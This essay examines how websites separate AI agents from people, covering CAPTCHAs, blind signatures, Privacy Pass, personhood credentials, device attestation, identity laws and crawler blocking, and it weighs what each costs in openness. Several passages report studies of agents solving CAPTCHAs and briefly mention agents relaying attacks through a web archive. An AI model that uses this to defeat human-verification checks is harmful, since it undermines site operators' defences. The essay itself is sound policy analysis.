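Even if honest agents sign their requests, the unsigned visitors will still include both people and agents that behave like people. A site that wants to tell them apart doesn't have to ask everyone for identification, because cryptography lets someone prove a single fact, such as being a real person or being over 18, without giving a name. But somebody has to check that fact first, and many sites and governments have chosen methods that reveal much more than necessary.

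### Puzzles that software can solve

Since the early 2000s, sites have used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Programs written for one type of puzzle have long been good at solving it. In a 2023 study, such programs solved 85% to 100% of several common types, while people solved 50% to 85% (cited by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类*, 2026). A script by two Swiss researchers uses mathematics from the 1970s to turn a rotated picture upright. It takes 0.006 seconds and solved all ten test puzzles (Pogorelec, *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, 2026).

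General-purpose agents have become much better at solving CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and every agent fell far short. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agent solved 90% of ordinary puzzles and 62% of harder ones. When the test also checked whether the agents' clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt, the best success rate fell to 45%. Even that is weak protection, because an agent with a 45% success rate has an 83% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Special training also helps agents, and raised an open-weight model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2% in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026).

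Newer models have had mixed results. GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a browser game of increasingly absurd puzzles. But *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) also quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that took so long to pick the odd shape out that the puzzle expired. An attacker whose agent gets stuck can pay a person a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzle.

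Sites have therefore begun to judge visitors by other signs. Cloudflare now offers a tool that watches a visitor's whole session, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Other systems look at the visitor's browser and account history, but *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that abusers can acquire those signs of trust too. These methods also work badly for people who avoid tracking. The rotated pictures came from sites whose visitors switch off JavaScript, the code that would let a site observe their mouse movements.

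A site can instead ask for an identity document, an approved phone or a payment. A fee excludes some poor people and does little to deter criminals who expect to earn more than they pay.

### A signature on an unseen number

Suppose a town library wants to let residents into an online forum without being able to find out what each of them wrote. It could check each person's library card and sign a token for them to show the forum. But with an ordinary signature, the library would see the token when signing it and could recognise it later.

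In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature, which solves this problem. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto an enclosed sheet that the signer never sees.

In an example with small numbers, the library publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. After each calculation, everyone keeps only the remainder from dividing by 33. The library signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number.

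1. A resident chooses 5 as her token and 2 as a secret blinding factor. She computes 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the library.
2. The library checks her card and signs the 7. Since 7<sup>7</sup> is 823,543, which leaves 28, it returns 28.
3. She divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14. This is the library's signature on 5.
4. She gives the forum 5 and 14. The forum cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. It records the 5 so that nobody can use the same token again.

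The third step works because raising to the 7th power undoes cubing, so the library's signature turned the hidden 2<sup>3</sup> back into 2, which the resident could divide out.

The library saw only 7 and 28. Even if the forum later shows it the 5 and the 14, the library can't tell whose they were, because other tokens could also have led to a 7, such as 32 with a blinding factor of 5.

Real systems replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. They also require tokens to have a special format. Otherwise a forger could pick 14 first, cube it, and present the resulting 5 as a signed token.

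### Tokens for the web

Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards, applies this idea to websites. One of its token types uses this kind of blind signature. An attester checks something about a visitor, for example that they have solved a puzzle. An issuer then signs a batch of tokens, which the visitor's device stores. Each website decides which issuers to trust. A token works only once, so a site can't use tokens to link two visits. Cloudflare has supported the system since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for relay services that hide people's IP addresses.

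The single-use design makes abuse harder to stop. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop tokens that would let visitors prove they have a good history with a site without revealing which user they are.

A visitor can also lose anonymity in ways the signature doesn't prevent. An issuer could secretly use a different key for each person, and the key that verifies a token would then reveal its owner. If an issuer signs only one token in a given minute and a site receives one a few seconds later, the issuer and the site could compare times and guess that it is the same token. IP addresses and cookies can also identify the visitor.

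A token is also only as reliable as the check required to get it. An agent that can solve a CAPTCHA can get a token that way. To show that a person is behind a visit, the attester needs a test that software can't pass.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed basing that test on AI's inability to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. A state could offer one to everybody with a tax number, for instance. Other issuers could rely on biometrics or on people who already know the applicant.

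The proposal's two main requirements are that each issuer gives a person at most one credential and that nobody can trace what the holder does with it, even if issuers and websites share their records.

Suppose someone uses a credential to join a forum. Her device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. The device can also compute a code from the forum's name and a secret in the credential. The code is the same whenever she returns to the forum but different on every other site. The forum can therefore ban her permanently without learning her name.

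Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single issuer controls who can take part. If the forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can have at most five accounts. Somebody who wants 10,000 accounts needs the help of about 2,000 people.

This gives people less anonymity than single-use tokens do. The forum still doesn't know who the member is, but it can connect all her visits, and if it bans her by mistake she can't simply start again.

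### Lent, refused and delegated

The cryptography can't stop people from selling or lending their credentials to agents. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets one credential open unlimited accounts. They propose limiting the number of accounts and regularly checking that the original holder still has the credential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people will rent out a credential for $10 and a site allows one account per credential. Ten thousand accounts would then cost $100,000, while paying people to solve 10,000 puzzles costs less than $100. The higher price would end most spam, but not frauds that make more than $10 per account. An attacker could also steal credentials from hijacked phones.

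Credentials may shut out people without documents. About 850 million people have no official identification, according to a figure cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest using several kinds of issuer and keeping credentials optional for basic services.

However, an optional credential may not stay optional in practice. Adler and colleagues argue that people with nothing to hide will verify their agents, so unverified ones will look suspicious. By the same reasoning, once most human visitors show a credential, sites may start to treat those who don't as bots, even without a law or an announcement.

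Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or an issuer could secretly create thousands of credentials for its own use. Outside audits and open-source software would help, and competing issuers would give people alternatives. But each additional issuer lets a person open more accounts, and sites have to trust that none of the issuers they accept is careless or corrupt.

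People may have good reasons to send an agent. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who would have booked them by hand. Adler and colleagues would let people use their credentials to vouch for agents. Anyone who failed to deal with harm their agents caused would lose that ability on a site for a time. Under this system, a credential would show that a person had vouched for the visitor, even if the visitor was an agent. That would be enough for a ticket seller to stop one buyer from taking a thousand seats, but a dating site might also want to know whether a person is writing the messages. To learn whom to sue, a victim would need a signature that names the agent's operator, because the credential wouldn't provide that information.

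### Trusting the device

Device attestation checks the visitor's equipment instead. A manufacturer builds a secret key into a protected chip in each phone. When a site requests a check, the chip signs a statement that the phone is genuine and runs approved software, and the site or its contractor verifies the signature.

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request such statements through the browser. Critics said it would let device and operating system makers control access to the web. Google withdrew the proposal the same year, according to Kushnir (2026), who writes for a company that competes with Google's CAPTCHAs.

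In April 2026, Google announced Fraud Defense, the successor to its widely used reCAPTCHA puzzles. Google Cloud says existing reCAPTCHA customers automatically became Fraud Defense customers. A visitor who looks suspicious may now have to scan a QR code with a phone. CyberInsider reports complaints that this requires either Google's software or a modern iPhone, and so excludes privacy-focused versions of Android.

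That criticism is fair, but Google calls the phone check experimental and still offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. Unfortunately, agents are learning to solve such puzzles, so a site under attack will have a reason to remove them.

Attestation is also poor evidence of personhood, because an agent can operate a genuine phone and one criminal can own fifty. Some designs can preserve anonymity quite well, but attestation limits the freedom to join the internet with any equipment. Cloudflare suggests that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser and still use the web. It says developers of these systems "should stop" if approved hardware becomes the only proof that sites accept.

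### What identity laws have done

South Korea took a much more direct approach in June 2007, when the government made 37 major sites, as well as government sites, verify the identity of people who posted, according to APC, an association of digital rights groups. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that the law followed several celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. Once verified, users could still post under a nickname.

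The law seems to have had little effect on abuse. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. Comparing two years can't show what would have happened without the law, but a large improvement should have been visible.

The law also gave websites a reason to hold data valuable to thieves. In July 2011, attackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular services in a country of 49 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted national ID numbers.

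South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's real-name law in August 2012. According to The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012), the judges said the law discouraged dissent by making people fear punishment, and they saw no evidence that it had achieved its goals. BBC News' *South Korea's real-name net law is rejected by court* (2012) reported that users had moved to foreign sites where they could still hide their identity, which put Korean sites at a disadvantage. The court also found that the law violated press freedom and people's right to control their personal information.

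The ruling did not end identity checks in South Korea. *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013) reported that mobile phone companies continued to require ID numbers. In 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold a requirement that people verify their identity before posting on public bodies' message boards, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

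China has gone further. Its large platforms already had to verify their users, and in 2024 two state bodies proposed a national internet identity. The scheme took effect in July 2025 and is officially voluntary. A person registers with the state and receives a code to give to websites in place of an ID number. Websites therefore hold less personal data, so a breach like the one in South Korea would do less harm. But the Ministry of Public Security helps run the scheme, and the state can match the code to a person, which Chaum's method prevents the issuer from doing.

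Democracies have recently introduced identity checks to protect children. Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, and Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks that December. Malaysia and Indonesia also have rules for social media, according to Tuta's *Age Verification*. Since a site can't tell in advance who is a child, adults often have to prove their age too.

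Many children get past age checks. CaraComp's *How to Bypass Age Verification* (2026) reports that about a third of British teenagers do. CaraComp sells facial recognition, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it is right, the checks may still deter many other teenagers. Some governments have responded by targeting the tools people use to avoid the checks. TechRadar's *Age verification failed. Regulating VPNs won't fix it* describes such an effort by Australia's online safety regulator.

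Leaks are a more serious problem, because they also harm people who obeyed the rules. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. Some users had sent theirs in to appeal a decision about their age. After a later exposure at another age-check system, Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argued that central stores of biometric data will inevitably be breached.

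The European Union's age-verification app is better designed. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, so a site receives only confirmation that the visitor is old enough. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that people still need an identity document or similar credential to set up the app, so thieves can target the data used at that stage. This is a weakness, but one check at set-up creates far fewer copies of a passport than a separate check at every site.

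### How much anonymity is left?

| Method | What the site learns | Who could connect a visit to a name? |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | The visitor, or someone helping, solved it | Nobody, from the puzzle alone |
| Privacy Pass token | The visitor passed some check | Nobody, if the issuer uses the same key for everyone and many people use it |
| Personhood credential | A real person holds it, and whether they have been there before | Nobody, if the system works as designed |
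| Device attestation | The visitor has an approved device | Possibly the manufacturer, depending on the design |
| EU age app | The visitor is old enough | Nobody, if the system works as designed |
| China's internet identity | A code that stands for a verified person | The state |
| Identity document | The visitor's legal name | The site or its contractor, and anyone who steals their records |

The table covers only what each method itself reveals, not what a visitor's browser or IP address may give away.

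Sites need different amounts of information about their visitors. A newspaper that wants to stop one visitor from requesting a million pages needs only anonymous tokens. A forum that holds votes has a good reason to ask for a personhood credential, and a bank needs a legal name.

Even knowing a visitor's legal name does little to protect a server from break-ins. A server has to run some code before it can check a visitor's credential, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in that code. A person with a valid credential could also have sent the SQL injection to the US education department, or had an agent send it.

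## What is lost when the internet closes?

An identity check reduces honest visitors' anonymity whether or not it keeps attackers out. Other restrictions on contact between strangers also cause losses. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can point to an invention that was never made or a message that someone was too afraid to send.

### What strangers have contributed

In the early 1990s, Microsoft Windows couldn't connect to the internet without extra software, and no large company hurried to write any. According to *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006), Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department of the University of Tasmania, wrote a program called Trumpet Winsock and distributed it himself. People used it to reach the early web, and Microsoft later built the same function into Windows.

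Home users could also pay for CompuServe, a closed network whose owner chose what it offered. CompuServe had almost two million subscribers by 1994, but its core functions had barely changed. Tattam would have needed a deal with the company to add anything to it. Zittrain, a legal scholar, calls a system generative if people with no connection to its makers can build on it and share the results. The same freedom allowed Robert Morris and others to release the worms without anyone's permission.

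Anonymity has let people pass on information that could have put them in danger. In 2015 a source using the name John Doe offered the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* what became the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files about offshore companies. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days of publication, and the source has never been publicly identified.

In 2010 Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian who worked for Google, anonymously ran a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom police had beaten to death. Facebook took the page down that November because its rules required real names, and restored it after a supporter in the United States agreed to use hers. Two months later, the page spread the call for the protests that brought down President Mubarak. Facebook's real-name rule had nearly kept the page offline without the Egyptian government having to do anything.

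Security researchers need to contact machines whose owners don't know them. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, let strangers read passwords and keys from the memory of encrypted web servers. A team that included the makers of ZMap scanned the internet for vulnerable machines. They emailed some of the owners first and held off on emailing the rest so they could compare the two groups. Just over a week later, about 40% of the first group had fixed the flaw, compared with 27% of the second.

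Much of what we know about unpatched servers, including the counts by Censys and Shadowserver, comes from internet-wide scans. Reputable scanners publish their addresses so that server owners can opt out, which also makes them the easiest scanners to block. A network that blocks them will look safer in the statistics, but criminals can keep scanning it from hijacked machines.

### Two early warnings

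In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) suggested that users' loss of trust in one another might be the most fundamental change the internet was going through. People who don't trust each other want devices between them to check or block traffic. Each device may be useful, but it can also interfere with applications that the device's makers never imagined. Blumenthal and Clark expected innovation to continue, but thought it might move from "the single creative person in the garage" to start-ups with tens of millions of dollars.

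They were right about distrust, since filters now stand between strangers almost everywhere, but they were less accurate about who would control those filters. They saw internet providers as perhaps the greater threat to the old design, because their customers' traffic passes through them. But nearly all web traffic is now encrypted, so providers can't read it. Much of the power went instead to the companies that make phones and browsers, and to those that websites hire to handle incoming traffic.

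The forecast about garages has only partly held up. A student started Facebook in a Harvard dormitory in 2004, and OpenClaw began in 2025 as one programmer's side project. But OpenClaw doesn't work without an AI model, and the best models come from a few companies that can afford to train them.

Zittrain worried more about the machines that people own. He argued that as long as a PC could run any program, people would sometimes run malicious ones, and that they would tire of the trouble and turn to safer devices that only the manufacturer could change. The manufacturer then keeps a lot of power over the device after selling it. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, the satellite company DirecTV broadcast a signal that disabled access cards that people had modified, and reportedly wrote "Game Over" into part of each card's memory.

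Phones have largely gone the way Zittrain (2008) feared in *The Future of the Internet*. The iPhone came out in 2007 and at first ran only Apple's own programs. A year later, Apple let in other programmers, but only through a store where it approves each app. Zittrain called such devices "contingently generative" because outsiders can build on them only while the maker allows it. Over a billion people now use an iPhone. Since 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow rival app stores in the EU. Android phones have long accepted programs from anywhere, but in August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. It gave malware as the reason and, after protests, promised an exception for experienced users.

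Zittrain predicted what people would end up using more accurately than he predicted why. Most people probably bought iPhones because they liked them, not because they feared worms. Insecurity also did not force PC users to choose between a safe machine and an open one, since Windows got a firewall and automatic updates and still runs programs from anyone.

### Turning machines away

Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the automated visitors they want to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in late summer 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand completely shut out GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. The share that refused Google's search crawler had stayed level since 2023, so sites were objecting to AI companies in particular.

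News sites are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did the same. An AI company that honors these refusals will therefore find it easier to collect misinformation than reputable news. The rise in refusals may be slowing, though. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a study of popular sites which found that refusals surged early and then grew more slowly, while a small but increasing number of sites invited AI crawlers.

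Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, so some sites now block them directly. Reuters and *Time* block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). Cloudflare has changed the default for many smaller sites. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, new sites on Cloudflare's network would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chose otherwise.

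Site owners have a real grievance, because people who get their answer from a chatbot often don't visit the page it came from and so never see the advertisements that pay for it. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, also writing for Cloudflare, report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that human visits fell by as much as 40% in under a year in some heavily crawled categories. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the figure, but the problem is plausible. A newspaper that earns nothing from its open pages may put them behind a paywall, so blocking some machines could help keep those pages open to people.

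Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, argues in its article *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) that the blocking has gone too far. He distinguishes between copying a site to train a model and asking a tool to read one page. His editing software checks his drafts against his sources, but it won't open pages from *The New York Times* or NBC News. He fears that if sites can block any tool, they may also block programs that read pages aloud to people with poor eyesight. He expects the largest technology companies to buy access while researchers, small businesses and ordinary users go without.

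The market is moving toward licensed access. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, and a graduate student can't negotiate 50 licences. But Masnick understates the difference between an agent and a browser. An agent can send a site far more requests than a person would, as happened to the US Department of Education. A site can limit the number of requests without blocking every tool that reads a page for somebody.

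### Holes in the record

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps copies of old web pages in its Wayback Machine. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, Nieman Lab, 2026) reports that most of the news sites blocking it are local. heise's *Fighting AI training* counts 382 blocking sites in Nieman Lab's sample, up more than 50% between January and May.

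Publishers fear that AI companies will copy their articles from the Internet Archive, but no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. In *Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, the Internet Archive says it limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for new kinds of scraping.

Archives can be a security problem. For example, agents relayed attacks through the Portuguese web archive. But an archive could stop fetching live pages on demand and still preserve old ones.

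If a local newspaper blocks the Internet Archive this year and goes bankrupt the next, historians may never be able to recover its website. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* points out that more than 2,100 newspapers have closed since 2004, including Denver's *Rocky Mountain News*, which closed in 2009 after 150 years.

Researchers are also losing material. Many sites block Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes free copies of large parts of the web. Both 2025 studies of robots.txt files relied on such collections to find out what sites used to allow, one using Common Crawl and the other the Internet Archive. If the blocking continues, researchers will find it harder to measure how much of the web has closed.

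### Safer, less open, or both?

The technology writer Azeem Azhar expects the internet to emerge from its current troubles "safer, and less open". In *The internet’s Wuhan moment* (Azhar, 2026), he cites an estimate by Cloudflare's Matthew Prince that agents will outnumber human users by 1,000 to one within five years.

The web is becoming less open, but much of the closure so far has little to do with safety. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot protects its income, but its server is as easy to break into as before. Fixing a server's security flaws makes the internet safer without closing anything. Azhar may still prove right, but closing the internet will make it safer only if people close the parts that attackers use.

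Komaitis and Chowdhury want to keep the network open and make people answer for what their agents do on it. A site or investigator could check who authorised an agent, what it was allowed to do, and for how long. The person who sent it could withdraw that permission. People could also switch between agents, so that no company's agent became their only way onto the internet. These measures would help with honest operators but not with criminals. They also leave open the hard question of who will divide the responsibility when an errand passes through the systems of several powerful companies.

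Those companies could also become gatekeepers by controlling which businesses agents consider. If people let an agent choose their insurance or groceries, they won't buy from a shop the agent never considers. In *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, Sine (2026) warns that AI companies might favour businesses that pay them or sign licensing deals. He proposes an open Agent Name Service, modelled on the domain name system, that would let any agent find any business.

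Sine is chief strategy and legal officer at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and could profit from a second naming system. His worry is still reasonable, but his remedy addresses only part of it. A directory can help an agent find a shop but can't make the agent recommend it. Domain names never guaranteed visitors either. Google still sends websites about 88% of their referral visits, according to Weiss and colleagues.

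### Shared points of failure

People who hand their security to a specialist usually get better protection than they could manage alone. But when millions choose the same specialist, one mistake can affect them all. Blumenthal and Clark noted in 2001 that centralising security creates "a common point of vulnerability".

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 was a routine file specifying which attacks the company's software should look for. The file referred to a 21st value, but the software had supplied only 20, so the software read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the 8.5 million crashed computers by hand. Parametrix, which insures companies against such failures, put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

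Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 began in the system it uses to tell bots from people. A database change doubled the size of a file that the system depends on. The file then exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's software, which crashed. ChatGPT, X and many other sites were unavailable or unreliable for about three hours, and some problems lasted almost six. On an older part of the network, websites stayed up but the system scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned people away.

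Less than three weeks later, another failure affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. The company's engineers had been trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. According to Weiss and colleagues, more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most visited sites now sit behind Cloudflare.

Relying on one company can make each customer safer and the whole more fragile. Suppose a town has ten pharmacies, each with its own computer system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the ten will practically never fail together. Now suppose all ten move to a provider that fails on only 0.1% of days. Each pharmacy becomes ten times as reliable, but about once every three years nobody in town can collect a prescription. (All these numbers are invented, and real failures are never fully independent.)

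Most small sites couldn't survive a modern flood of traffic without a company like Cloudflare, so they can't stop using one. They can keep a second way to reach their customers, and a pharmacy can keep a paper procedure as a backup.

### Controls that governments can use

Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 283 deliberate internet shutdowns in 39 countries in 2023 and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Myanmar had 85 of the 2024 shutdowns and India had 84. Better monitoring may explain some of the increase. Governments were shutting down the internet long before anyone worried about AI agents.

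A full shutdown also hurts the government that orders it, because banks and shops stop working. Russia has found a less disruptive method. Its authorities repeatedly cut mobile internet in 2025, saying that this would hinder Ukrainian drones. In September the digital ministry published a list of services that would keep working during these cuts, including government websites and popular Russian shops and social networks. Blocking everything except an approved list is known as default deny. Because it lets shops keep trading, a government can block the rest of the internet for longer.

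Locked devices give governments another means of control. Zittrain warned in 2006 that authoritarian states could adopt whatever tools Western companies built to make PCs safer. In October 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, Apple removed an app that people in Hong Kong used to track the police during protests. The app's map stayed available as a website, which iPhone owners could open without Apple's approval.

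Blumenthal and Clark observed that most people who value free speech side with a "dissident" whose messages a repressive government wants to block, but are less sure if the sender is called a "terrorist". The blocking equipment works the same way in both cases.

### What each remedy costs

The remedies differ in which kinds of openness they reduce (the freedom to join and build, global reachability, anonymity, or the freedom to read what others publish):

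| Remedy | Openness it reduces | Who bears the loss | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Almost none | Owners of old equipment that they have to replace | No need |
| Refusing strangers on private machines | Reachability | Researchers who scan, and hobbyists who run servers at home | Yes, the owner can change a rule |
| Voluntary signing by agents | None at first | Small operators, if sites start to expect signatures | Yes, while it stays voluntary |
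| Refusing unsigned visitors | Anonymity, and the freedom to build | Start-ups, researchers and people who use unusual software | With difficulty, once many sites depend on it |
| Personhood credentials | Some anonymity | People whom no issuer will accept | With difficulty, for the same reason |
| Identity documents | Anonymity | Dissidents and sources, and anyone whose document leaks | Courts can strike down a law, but nobody can recall leaked data |
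| Approved devices only | The freedom to join | People with old or independent devices | With difficulty, because manufacturers build the check into hardware |
| Blocking crawlers and archives | The freedom to read | Readers, researchers and historians | Yes for the rule, no for pages that disappear unsaved |

### Who decides?

The owners of websites and machines officially make most of these choices, but many keep the default, so the companies that set defaults have a lot of influence. In July 2026, for example, Cloudflare planned to treat any crawler that gathers pages for both search and AI training, such as Google's, as a training crawler. Under the plan, from 15 September, customers who blocked training crawlers would also have blocked Google's search crawler unless they changed a setting.

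Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and still appear in search results. According to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026), Google and Apple honour these refusals, but Microsoft's Bing did not yet support them in robots.txt. The arrangement was better for site owners than the original plan, but it depended on four companies.

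Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth", but concede that their system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which objects to signed bots, similarly fears that sites will use signatures to shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid, and that archivists and start-ups will lose access as a result. The signing standard doesn't require any site to exclude these groups, but it would make excluding them much easier.

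Governments can make the internet more closed or more open. Russia decides which services its people can reach during a shutdown, while the European Union made Apple allow rival app stores. Website owners can change a setting or move to another provider, but a historian in 2050 who wants to read a local newspaper from 2026 will depend on what its publisher let the archives save.
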